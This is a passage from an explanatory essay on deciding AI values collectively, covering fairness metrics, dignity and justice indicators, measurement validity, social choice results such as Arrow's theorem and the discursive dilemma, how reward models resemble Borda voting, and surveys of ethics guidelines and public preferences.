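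Team 2 adopted both conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness, although two of its members had raised objections in their individual sessions that count against these metrics. The participant who proposed the compromise had warned that age affects a person's credit history and employment, so comparing only people with the same history, as conditional statistical parity does, could hide a disadvantage of age. Another had noticed that changing the recorded age barely changed the model's predictions, even though the age groups fared differently, which counts against counterfactual fairness. These objections seem to have been dropped, and the paper doesn't report that anybody answered them. It also doesn't report any agreed limits, and without them a tester cannot say whether a system passes.

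*I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, gave individuals a freer choice. In sessions of nearly two hours, participants decided which of 20 recorded features the lender should check for unfairness, which metric suited each feature and how much unfairness to allow. They could also invent metrics. The analysis leaves out four of the 30 people recruited because they thought fairness meant basing the decision on what an applicant could afford, which concerns the model's inputs rather than its outcomes. The exclusion makes sense for the research question, but a lender that did the same would overlook a view of fairness that some of its customers hold.

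The 26 participants chose about six features each, and 15 included whether the applicant had given a telephone number. Twenty used different metrics for different features. Of the 128 pairings of a feature with a metric, 28 used a participant's own definition, usually a combination of existing ones. Again, nobody chose demographic parity. Ten people changed their priorities during the session, so a recorded preference can depend on when it was recorded.

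In both studies the model already existed. Curto and Comim (2023), in *Fairness*, propose involving stakeholders earlier, through a process called the Stakeholders' Agreement on Fairness. The development team first studies the setting and the likely risks, then identifies everyone the system will affect, including vulnerable groups. The team and these stakeholders agree on the system's fairness goals, and they may conclude that nobody should build it. If the project goes ahead, stakeholders take part in design sessions, and the team looks for bias at each stage from the training data to monitoring after launch. The team also explains to users which imperfect trade-offs it has made. Curto and Comim reason that since fairness has no single interpretation, people have to work one out for each system through dialogue. They had not yet tried the process in case studies. The process would give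 people a say over questions that the EARN teams never got to discuss, though it has no formula for resolving a deadlock like Team 2's.

### Dignity

Dignity is the foundation of Aizenberg and van den Hoven's method, but dignity has no equivalent of a false positive rate. The best-known legal test comes from Germany, whose constitution begins by declaring human dignity inviolable. German lawyers, borrowing from Kant, explain this as a ban on treating a person as a mere object. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court overturned a provision that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because the state would have treated innocent passengers as objects by using their deaths to save people on the ground, however many that might be.

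Suppose the lender adopts three requirements to stand in for the ban on treating people as mere objects. Staff must review every automated refusal, applicants must be able to put their case before a refusal becomes final, and the chatbot that delivers the decision must not produce anything degrading. The first two are realistic because European data protection law already gives people the right to human intervention and to express their view in some automated decisions.

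The lender could meet all three requirements and still treat its applicants as objects. A reviewer might confirm 300 refusals a day with one click each, and the log would show that a human had reviewed every one. A tester could plant errors in some of the files and count how many the reviewer catches. That would expose careless reviewing, but it wouldn't help applicants whose reviewer reads every file carefully but has no authority to overrule the score. The hearing might be a text box that nobody reads. A tester could submit the same application twice, once with a good explanation for some missed payments, and see whether anybody responds to it.

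The ban on degrading output is easy to test for insults, which a filter can catch. But Curto and Comim, following the philosopher Deborah Hellman, hold that wrongful discrimination demeans people by denying their equal moral worth, and a polite letter can do that. If the lender sends polite rejections to everyone from one housing estate because it considers them not worth assessing, the filter won't flag the letters. A second language model might catch more, but it would need testing too. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines language models used as judges, using the measurement tests described below.

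Another option is to ask applicants whether they felt respected. Researchers call this interactional fairness, and Luo and colleagues describe it as relatively hard to measure. The patient in Riyadh whose health workers questioned the caregiver instead would probably have given a useful answer, and the problem would not have shown up in any log of the patient's communication aid. But such answers can mislead, because people can feel respected by a salesman who is deceiving them or slighted by a proper refusal.

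The three requirements are therefore more useful for detecting violations than for showing that dignity is secure. They also aren't always necessary, since a computer that approves a loan without human review doesn't reduce the applicant to a mere object. Where they matter, the German ruling suggests treating them as minimum conditions rather than averaging them with other grades.

Agreement does not settle what dignity requires either. In 1995 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, upheld a town's ban on "dwarf-tossing" as an affront to human dignity. Manuel Wackenheim, the performer whom customers threw, had consented and fought the ban in court. He thought dignity consisted in having a job. The court treated dignity as a limit on what anybody may do to a human being, while Wackenheim treated it as a person's control over his own life. A workshop of performers and customers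 would have approved the show unanimously, but the court would still have upheld the ban.

### Justice

The AI Ethics Impact Group drew up an illustrative table for justice with 18 indicators and five criteria: assessing trade-offs, assessing possible sources of bias, social justice, detecting and preventing bias, and participatory procedures. The group deliberately defines justice more broadly than most fairness guidelines do. Under social justice, for example, it includes the "click work" of people who label training data, often in Asia and without minimum-wage protection.

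Distributive justice concerns who gets which benefits and burdens, while procedural justice concerns how decisions are made, including whether the people affected can take part, see the reasons and complain. Most of the 18 indicators are procedural. They cover whether the developer has examined the system's goals for discriminatory effects, whether outsiders can get access to evaluate it, whether anyone can start a bias assessment and whether affected groups have a regular way to participate.

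Even some of the indicators with a distributive purpose record only a procedure. The one on click work records whether anyone has evaluated the labellers' working conditions, with the top rating for evaluation by an external body. A supplier could get that rating even if the evaluation found the labellers badly underpaid. A lender might publish its biases, answer every complaint and consult residents twice a year, but refuse nearly everyone in a poor district because they have no savings. Another might spread its loans evenly across districts but give applicants no reasons for its decisions and no way to appeal. An overall grade would obscure the fact that the first lender does well on procedural justice and the second on one view of distributive justice.

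The table addresses distribution most directly in its indicator on biased training data, whose best answer is that "demographic parity, equality of odds and opportunities are ensured". Equality of odds is much the same as error rate balance. If the answer refers to the system's decisions, it would be true of few useful systems. A program flags a share *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR of a group with base rate *p*. When two groups have the same TPR and FPR, their flagging rates differ by the gap between their base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). If the lender's program has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10% in both groups, it flags 250 people in group A (180 defaulters and 70 others) and 150 in group B (60 and 90), so equality of odds holds and demographic parity fails. Both can hold only if the base rates are equal or the program flags defaulters no more often than anyone else, which would make it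 useless.

The AI Ethics Impact Group says its tables are a work in progress that people would have to negotiate further before using. Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, regard the group's approach as deterministic. In their own framework, some criteria for the same value exclude each other, and stakeholders with different standpoints have to negotiate which to apply. For justice, they would have to choose a theory of distribution, which the table does not specify. In Curto and Comim's example, a recruiting program using an approach derived from John Rawls would give priority to applicants from worse-off areas, whereas one using an approach based on group identity would favour members of vulnerable groups. These policies would select different people, but a supplier could score well on the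 procedural indicators with either.

### Whether a measure captures the value

Social scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. Jacobs and Wallach bring together social scientists' methods for checking such measures. Reliability means that a measure gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. One New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. Validity means that the results are meaningful and useful as a measure of the thing named. It is always a matter of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of it. The table applies their tests to an invented measure of dignity, the share of the lender's refusals that a human has reviewed.

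| Test | What it asks | Applied to the share of refusals reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does the result stay the same if nothing has changed? | Two counts of the same month's log should match |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A lender with no reviewers should score zero |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | It ignores how staff speak to applicants |
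| Convergent validity | Does it agree with measures that have already proved sound? | Interviews with applicants might give a different picture |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else by mistake? | It may mainly reflect the staffing budget |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that are not part of it? | More review should mean more corrected errors |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers expect of the concept? | Applicants should feel less like a number where review is common |
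| Consequential validity | What happens when people rely on it? | Staff may rush through files to reach 100% |

A measure can look sensible but still fail badly on the later tests. American hospitals picked patients for extra care using programs that estimated a patient's needs from the cost of their past care. Jacobs and Wallach report an analysis of one such program, in which only 18% of the patients it picked were black. Black patients had less access to care, so less had been spent on them than on white patients with the same needs. Comparing the program with another based on costs would not have revealed the problem, because the two would have agreed.

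Agreement in a workshop mostly provides face validity, because participants confirm that a requirement looks right to them. They can add to content validity when they notice something missing, as the health workers in the Dutch lung trial did with shortness of breath, and they may foresee harmful consequences. But data are needed to determine whether reviewers correct mistakes or whether costs track needs.

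These tests assume that people know what they are trying to measure. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) contrasts a dispute over whether a picture is painted in oils or tempera with one over whether it is a work of art. In the first, people normally agree on what the words mean, and examining the paint can settle the matter. In the second, they may disagree about what art is. Gallie called concepts like art essentially contested. They express a value judgement, and people keep disputing their proper use, with respectable arguments on each side.

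Jacobs and Wallach place fairness among these concepts. Whether the lender's PPV is really 60% in both groups is like the question about oil paint, but whether predictive parity matters more than error rate balance is like the question about art. Researchers in some traditions refuse to measure a concept until everyone shares one understanding of it. Jacobs and Wallach ask only that whoever uses a measure state which understanding it represents. The lender would then report "predictive parity between men and women, to within five points" instead of calling its program "fair". Customers who care more about false alarms could see that nobody had tested for false alarms.

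The label can also become an excuse for not defining a value, especially dignity, which critics already call hopelessly vague. And some disputes that look like conflicts of values are misunderstandings. Participants in the EARN study still disagreed after an hour of explanation, which suggests a real difference of values. But eight of the 18 found the software cognitively challenging, and one called comparing the metrics "mind-twisting", so better explanations might have removed some of the disagreement.

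## What the mathematics of combining judgements shows

The three EARN teams began with similar mixes of opinion but reached different agreements, and a points system would have produced a fourth result. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of rules for combining many people's judgements, explains why this is common. The choice of rule can decide the outcome, and no rule has every property people would want.

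### Choices that come before any rule

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) argues that designers have to choose whose values count (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Different choices produce different "views of society", so he argues that society has no single aggregate view for designers to discover.

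Baum's main example is a self-driving car. Driving faster saves the occupants time but causes more pollution for everyone else. If the car learns its speed from its occupants, nobody outside the car has standing. Measurement matters even with a single occupant. An environmentalist who drives fast will teach the car to drive fast if it records their driving, but to save energy if it asks how they think they ought to drive. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount future gains and losses. The rates ranged from −6% to infinity, and much of the variation seems to come from the method of measurement. Baum's warning about aggregation is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from everyone who wrote to it. The people who wrote most had the most influence, and they taught it obscenities.

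Designers can't leave these choices to the process, because they must be made before it can start. American women, for example, first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. In the hospital, whoever sends the workshop invitations decides whether relatives have standing. Seth Baum concludes that consulting society reduces how much designers impose their own ethics but cannot eliminate it. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) similarly argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's views moves the moral commitments somewhere else, often where they are hard to see.

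### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Suppose the hospital gives patients, clinicians and managers one vote each on how its assistant should explain a treatment. The assistant can tell the patient alone, ask the patient first whether to include the family, or routinely include the family. The managers want a fixed rule that staff don't have to check each time, so they rank asking the patient last.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
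|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Patient alone | Ask first | Include family |
| Clinicians | Ask first | Include family | Patient alone |
| Managers | Include family | Patient alone | Ask first |

Patients and managers prefer "patient alone" to "ask first". Patients and clinicians prefer "ask first" to "include family". Clinicians and managers prefer "include family" to "patient alone". The majority preferences form a cycle, although each group's own ranking is coherent, so whichever option the hospital adopts, two of the three groups would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

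A chair who knows the rankings can also pick the winner by choosing the order of the votes. If the first vote is between "patient alone" and "ask first", and the winner then faces "include family", "include family" wins. If the first vote is between "ask first" and "include family", "patient alone" wins the second. If the first vote is between "include family" and "patient alone", "ask first" wins the second.

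The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether some cleverer rule could avoid this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that a rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking might have to meet:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule can handle any combination of coherent individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
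- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting on pairs of options meets four of them but can produce a cycle. Arrow's problem arises only when several people's rankings have to be combined, whereas even one person deciding alone would face the conflict between fairness metrics.

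Arrow's theorem shows that a hospital cannot choose a rule before knowing anybody's views and rely on it to meet all the conditions whatever those views turn out to be. Majority voting still gives a clear ranking for many combinations of views, including any in which two of the hospital's three groups agree completely. Arrow regarded the conditions as value judgements and recognised that meeting them all is not always desirable.

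One attempt to weaken Arrow's conditions is relevant to consensus. It requires the group's strict preferences to be consistent, but not its ties, so A could tie with B and B with C even though the group prefers A to C. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that, with Arrow's other conditions in place, the only rules this allows are oligarchies. In an oligarchy, some set of people can settle a question when they all agree, and each of them can block any strict preference that goes against their own. A committee that works by unanimity is an oligarchy that includes every member. Its strict preferences never form a cycle, but it leaves every disputed question tied, and in practice a tie usually favours whatever the hospital already does.

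### When the premises pass and the conclusion fails

The hospital might do better to ask people for their reasons instead of their rankings. Suppose everyone agrees that the hospital should deploy the assistant if and only if it is accurate and contestable, meaning that patients can effectively challenge its recommendations.

| | Is it accurate? | Is it contestable? | Should the hospital deploy it? |
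|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patients | Yes | No | No |
| Managers | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each group reasons correctly, but the majority's judgements contradict each other. If the supplier asked why the hospital had rejected the assistant, the minutes would show that the hospital considers it accurate and contestable, and considers that enough to accept it.

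This is the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2001) proves that no procedure for combining judgements on connected questions can always give a consistent and complete result while meeting some modest conditions: accepting any consistent judgements that individuals might hold, counting everyone equally, and treating every question in the same way. The problem therefore isn't limited to majority voting or to particular cases. It affects any group that has to decide on several premises, and List and Pettit mention committees that make appointments or award contracts. A panel buying an AI system against a list of criteria is in the same position.

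The hospital could follow the majorities on accuracy and contestability and deploy, or follow only the vote on deployment and refuse. *Judgment Aggregation* (Grossi and Pigozzi, 2012) quotes an observation that List and Pettit's approach treats all propositions alike, which removes the distinction between premises and conclusions. This makes a general theory possible, but according to the same observation, it may be a "questionable simplification" in law, where reasons and verdicts have different roles. It may also be one for the hospital, which owes patients and suppliers an explanation as well as a decision.

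### Adding up local agreements

The examples so far have involved one system in one place, but Ostrogorski's paradox arises when people decide about several. Suppose a government wants a policy on human review for AI in hospitals, lending and school admissions. Under policy X, a person reviews every decision before it takes effect. Under policy Y, a person reviews a decision only when somebody asks. Every citizen has a view on all three contexts.

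| Share of citizens | Hospitals | Lending | Schools | Prefers in most contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | X | X | Y | X |
| 20% | X | Y | X | X |
| 20% | Y | X | X | X |
| 40% | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Result | Y, by 60% | Y, by 60% | Y, by 60% | X, by 60% |

Y would comfortably win a separate vote in each of the three contexts. But if people voted once on which policy they preferred overall, and gave each context the same weight, X would win just as comfortably.

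With Y everywhere, 60% of citizens get their way in only one context out of three. But the other 40% get their way in all three, so Y matches 60% of all individual judgements and X only 40%. A government that wants to satisfy as many judgements as possible should choose Y, whereas one that wants most people to get their way in most contexts should choose X.

So nobody can infer general support for a policy from a run of local agreements, even if every local process was faultless and the same people took part in each. Real cases are harder because a hospital consults only patients and a bank consults only borrowers. The result can also depend on how officials group the local results. Suppose nine hospitals vote, five for Y and four for X. If they belong to three regions that divide 2–1, 2–1 and 0–3 between X and Y, then X wins two of the three regions. Baum points to the same effect in American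 presidential elections, where a candidate can win the most votes nationally and still lose.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, recommend that stakeholders authorise each use of an AI system separately, because their preferences may differ greatly between uses. That is sensible for decisions about lending or schools. Separate votes can also discourage tactical voting. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show that when a system faces many separate decisions and people vote on each independently, nobody gains by misreporting their preferences, provided that each person's benefit adds up linearly across features of the outcomes. But honest votes don't remove the paradox, because the citizens in the table could all vote sincerely in every context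 and still end up with three policies that 60% of them would swap for the opposite three.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

When developers fit a reward model's Bradley–Terry scores to people's comparisons, they are in effect applying a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), shows that when raters disagree, the method closely resembles the Borda count, which gives each candidate points for its place on every voter's list.

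The theorem covers an idealised case with one prompt, a fixed set of answers, unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and freedom to give any answer any score. An answer's Borda score is then the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random answer from the set. The proof has three steps.

1. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until the predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible. If an answer wins more often than its score predicts, raising the score improves the fit. If it wins less often, lowering the score does.
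2. At the best fit, no such adjustment can help. Each answer's average predicted win rate therefore equals its actual win rate, which is its Borda score. In symbols, Borda(*y*) is the average of 1/(1 + exp(*r*(*z*) − *r*(*y*))) over all answers *z* in the set, where *r* is the fitted score. (This average can include the answer's tie with itself, which does not affect the order.)
3. That average always rises when *r*(*y*) rises. An answer therefore has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

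In the first section, sixty of the hundred raters preferred the reply that addresses the patient alone to the one that brings in the family. A third reply could first ask the patient whether to include the family. Suppose the sixty rank the replies "patient alone", "ask first", "include family", and the other forty rank them "ask first", "include family", "patient alone". The table gives each reply's win rate against the others in the set.

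| Replies that raters compare | Patient alone | Ask first | Include family |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Patient alone" and "ask first" only | 60% | 40% | – |
| All three | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| All three, with "ask first" in four wordings | 60% | 58% (each wording) | 8% |

With all three replies in the set, "ask first" comes top, even though sixty of the hundred raters prefer "patient alone" to it. It wins because every rater prefers it to "include family". Fitting the Bradley–Terry model by hand gives scores of about 0.31 for "ask first", 0 for "patient alone" and −1.24 for "include family". The model predicts that 58% of raters would choose "ask first" over "patient alone", but 40% did.

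This is what Halpern and colleagues mean when they say that Borda favours breadth of acceptability. An answer that nearly everyone finds tolerable can beat one that a majority likes best. People who value consensus may welcome this, since "ask first" is nobody's last choice. The classic objection is that Borda also rewards blandness, because an answer that is never anyone's last choice may have little else to recommend it. Borda's ranking of two answers also depends on what else is in the set, which a rater who sees only pairs can't tell. As the table's first two rows show, adding "include family" reverses the order of the other two replies although nobody has changed their mind about them. This breaks Arrow's independence condition.

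The bottom row shows the effect of near-duplicates, which social choice theorists call clones. The language models that generate the candidate answers tend to repeat the same answer in slightly different words. Here "ask first" appears four times. Its versions tie with one another, which lowers their average and puts "patient alone" in the lead. Two or three extra copies of "include family", by contrast, would extend the lead of "ask first" by giving it more easy wins. In both cases, the result depends on how often the model happened to generate an answer, which has nothing to do with anybody's values. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers in crowded regions, so that adding a near-copy barely changes the scores. Someone still has to define how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies, since answers such as "ask the patient" and "ask the patient,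 unless a relative is present" are worded similarly but affect the patient differently.

Other technical decisions can change the winner without anybody regarding them as ethical. Many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair, not the size of the majority. Training then follows a different rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. "Patient alone" wins both of its contests, so it comes first. The strength of the later training also matters. In the idealised case, if two answers' scores differ by 0.31, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by about 1.4. At ten times the strength, it multiplies them by more than 20.

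Real reward models depart from the theorem because they have to score answers that no rater has seen. A single set of parameters produces all the scores, so improving the fit for one pair of answers can worsen it for another. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model that is linear in fixed features of the text can score one answer higher even when every rater prefers the other. The proof does not show that such cases are common, but they violate unanimity, which is the strongest agreement a group can reach and which Borda always respects.

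### Judgements whose context nobody recorded

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences raters' choices but isn't available to the reward model, such as their income, their country or the instructions they were following. Its main example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Developers ask users whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the students who needed to know about the grant.

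Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose one unit of benefit by reading about the grant, while the poorer 20% gain ten. Mentioning the grant then produces an average gain of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, yet 80% of the comparisons favour the answer that leaves it out. If the poorer users gain only one unit, the average becomes a loss of 0.6, but the comparisons stay the same. More data would not help, because a comparison records which answer somebody preferred and not how much it mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average benefit from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

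Hidden context doesn't harm the ranking if it acts like the same random noise on every answer. A rater's lapses of attention might come close to that, but income does not, because it affects answers about grants far more than answers about essay deadlines.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured the effect on real data. They trained reward models on a public set of comparisons in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They then tested the models on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on the helpfulness judgements preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 52% of cases, and the model trained only on the harmlessness judgements did so in 4%. A model trained on both sets, with no record of which question each rater had answered, did so in 25%.

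Their partial remedy is to have the model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range suggests that something unrecorded is dividing the raters. If the developers then judge each answer by the bottom of its range, they penalise answers that some raters would strongly dislike. The best variant cut the rate of harmful preferences to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The method reveals that raters disagree, but not who they are or why. Its caution can also harm minorities. If well-off users strongly disliked reading about the Pell Grant, judging by the bottom of the range could suppress it too.

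In the hospital example, the obvious precaution is to record where each judgement came from. If the sixty raters worked in one country and the forty in another, developers could then fit a separate set of scores for each country, and each hospital would get the reply its own raters preferred. Without that record, both hospitals would get "ask first", or whatever else the pooled data favour.

Raters who understand the rule can also exploit it. Borda is said to have told critics who raised this weakness that his scheme was for honest people. For example, if 21 of the 60 who favour "patient alone" pretended to prefer "include family" to "ask first", the win rate of "ask first" would fall from 70% to just under 60%, and "patient alone" would win.

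### Ways out, and what they cost

Arrow's theorem assumes that people supply only rankings, so one way to avoid its result is to ask them for more information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes median grading, in which people grade every option on a scale such as "excellent" to "terrible" and the group ranks the options by their middle grade. With an odd number of people, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. But "acceptable" has to mean much the same to everybody. If some patients call a rule "poor" when others with the same opinion would call it "acceptable", the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's applies.

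Asking how strongly people feel requires even more, because it helps only if strength can be compared between people. Baum notes that some people hold "protected" values that they refuse to trade for anything else. If one patient holds that nobody may ever tell relatives without consent, and another that nobody may ever exclude the family, their views have infinite strength in opposite directions. Language-model developers could begin more modestly by collecting preferences among three answers instead of two, as Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. Halpern and colleagues report that even two comparisons from each rater can be enough to identify the different types of rater, under some mathematical assumptions. With only one comparison from each rater, developers cannot distinguish an indifferent population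 from one that is bitterly and evenly divided. If designers knew each person's preferences, and the linear assumption held, they could also use the method of Wojtowicz and colleagues to maximise total benefit while limiting how much any individual or group loses, though somebody would still have to set the limit.

Deliberation can also prevent cycles, because they arise only from a particular kind of disagreement. The hospital's options can be placed on a line from least to most family involvement: "patient alone", "ask first", "include family". Patients and clinicians each have a favourite point on this line and like options less the further they are from it. Theorists call such preferences single-peaked. The managers' preferences aren't, because they prefer both ends of the line to the middle. If a discussion convinced them that asking takes ten seconds, they might move "ask first" up to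 second place, and it would then beat each of the other options by two votes to one. The economist Duncan Black proved that when an odd number of voters all have single-peaked preferences along the same line, majority voting always yields a ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. The managers would still want to include the family, but they would agree with the others on what the disagreement was about. That is less than a consensus, but it is enough for majority voting to produce a ranking.

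The evidence that discussion makes preferences more single-peaked is encouraging but limited. The encyclopedia cites List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013) for empirical findings that deliberation sometimes has this effect. Deliberation may work less well where a value has several dimensions. Hospital staff who care about privacy, speed and family harmony may not line up their options in the same order, and a facilitator who insists on one order makes a substantive choice for them.

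Numerical limits are easier to combine because they already fall in order along a number line. Bachmann and colleagues suggest taking the median of people's thresholds to limit the influence of outliers and tactical answers. If one participant in the first EARN study whose limit was 30 percentage points had claimed to accept 100, the average limit would have risen by almost four points, while the median would not have changed. A lender needs both metrics and limits, but Bachmann and colleagues know of no method that chooses them together with guarantees of fairness.

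In a discursive dilemma, the hospital can agree to vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows. Its decisions then have consistent reasons. But the hospital may deploy an assistant that two of its three groups think it should reject, and voting this way invites tactical voting. Patients who believe that the assistant is accurate but not contestable could block it by claiming to doubt its accuracy. The result also depends on how the premises are drafted. If the hospital had asked one question, "Is it accurate and contestable?", the answer would have been no. Voting on the premises makes most sense when they are matters of fact that the voters are competent to judge, which is where the jury theorem (covered later) applies.

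When preferences form a cycle, a group can also choose at random instead of settling on one winner. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, which set each option's probability so that no other lottery would be preferred on average. In the hospital's cycle, each option would get a probability of one third. Among rules that use only anonymous comparisons, maximal lotteries give the best guarantee against large losses of total benefit. They may suit a chatbot that suggests poems, but patients could reasonably object if chance decided whether their relatives heard a diagnosis.

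For written constitutions, Bachmann and colleagues propose multi-winner voting, which would select a set of principles as the constitution instead of ranking them all. Suppose a hundred people are choosing five principles. Sixty approve the same five about individual choice, and forty approve a different five about family and community. Taking the five most popular principles would select all five from the sixty's list, while a proportional rule would select three from that list and two from the forty's. Existing projects such as Collective Constitutional AI gather principles from the public, but Bachmann and colleagues say they lack formal guarantees of this kind.

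A proportional constitution represents more people because it postpones resolving their disagreements. For example, it might require the assistant both to let patients decide who hears their results and to treat families as partners in care. When a daughter asks about her mother's scan, the two principles conflict, and either the model's trainers or the model itself must decide which one prevails.

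## Surveys of how far values are shared

If everyone ranked the options in the same order, any sensible rule for combining their rankings would return that order. How hard aggregation is in practice therefore depends on how far people already agree. Researchers have looked for agreement in published guidelines and in surveys of a thousand to two million people. They have found agreement on the words for values much more easily than agreement on particular cases.

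### What 84 guidelines have in common

*Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviews 84 documents, 88% of them from after 2016. Companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. The review groups the documents' contents under 11 principles.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the terms the reviewers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure, communication |
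| Justice and fairness | 68 | non-discrimination, diversity, accessibility, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | safety, security, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, self-determination |
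| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

No principle appeared in every document, but the first five each appeared in more than half. Part of this convergence comes from how broad some of the headings were. A guideline that asked for accessible software and one that asked for legal redress both counted towards justice and fairness, whereas a guideline counted towards dignity only if it used that word.

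Even under the same heading, the documents recommended different things. For transparency, some recommended that developers disclose source code, and others that they disclose the system's limitations, its use of data or its investors. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mostly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. A supplier could cite a guideline on transparency whether it published the hospital assistant's code or told patients in plain words that software had helped with their diagnosis, although few patients would benefit from the published code.

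The United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the 84 documents. African and South American countries appeared only through international bodies. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, the search covered only English, German, French, Italian and Greek. The list contains no document from China, which may reflect the limits of the search more than Chinese views.

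### The same values in four deployments

Organisations wrote those guidelines, and the public might have chosen differently. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked three groups of Americans about 12 values from such guidelines. The groups were a sample of 743 people that matched the census, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling data) and 175 AI practitioners. After the researchers removed inattentive respondents, 516, 607 and 140 remained.

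Respondents first picked the five values they thought most important for AI in general. They then rated values for particular systems that predict disease for a clinic, predict repayment for a bank, match ads to viewers for an advertiser, and recommend films for a streaming company. Finally, they said what developers should do when two values conflict, for example when collecting less sensitive data would make predictions less accurate.

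In the census-matched group, 76% put safety among the five values they chose, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, and they rated most values as less important. Politics probably explains some of this, since liberal respondents favoured fairness more, and 52% of the practitioners called themselves liberal, against 26% of the public. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about 27% of the difference over fairness. The practitioner sample was also unusual, because 156 of the original 175 had answered a call on Twitter.

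When values conflicted, most respondents put privacy above both performance and fairness, and safety above both autonomy and transparency, across the four deployments. But they split almost evenly between fairness and performance, putting performance first for the clinic and the streaming service, and fairness first for the bank and the advertiser. The stakes can't explain this pattern, because the researchers had chosen the clinic and the bank as the high-stakes cases. A company that applied survey results about its lending software to its medical software would have put fairness first where respondents preferred performance.

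The deployment, the sample and the respondents' backgrounds together explained at most 8% of the variation in answers about conflicts. Most of the disagreement was between people who were alike on these factors, though careless answering must account for some of it. Adding a few women or a few conservatives to a design team would therefore be a poor way to predict the public's answers. The survey did not lead to a change in any product. Jakesch and colleagues suggest using guidelines to ask practitioners to justify any choice that goes against a widely held preference, but warn that consensus alone may not justify a requirement for a particular use.

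### The Moral Machine and its critics

The best-known study of differences between countries is the Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016. It showed visitors a self-driving car that could not avoid killing somebody, and asked them what the car should do. In one dilemma, the car could stay on course and kill three elderly pedestrians or swerve and kill its three passengers. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas differed in nine factors, including the number, age, sex, fitness and social status of the victims, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

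Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing the young was 49 percentage points higher than that of sparing the old, so visitors saved the young in roughly three out of four cases.

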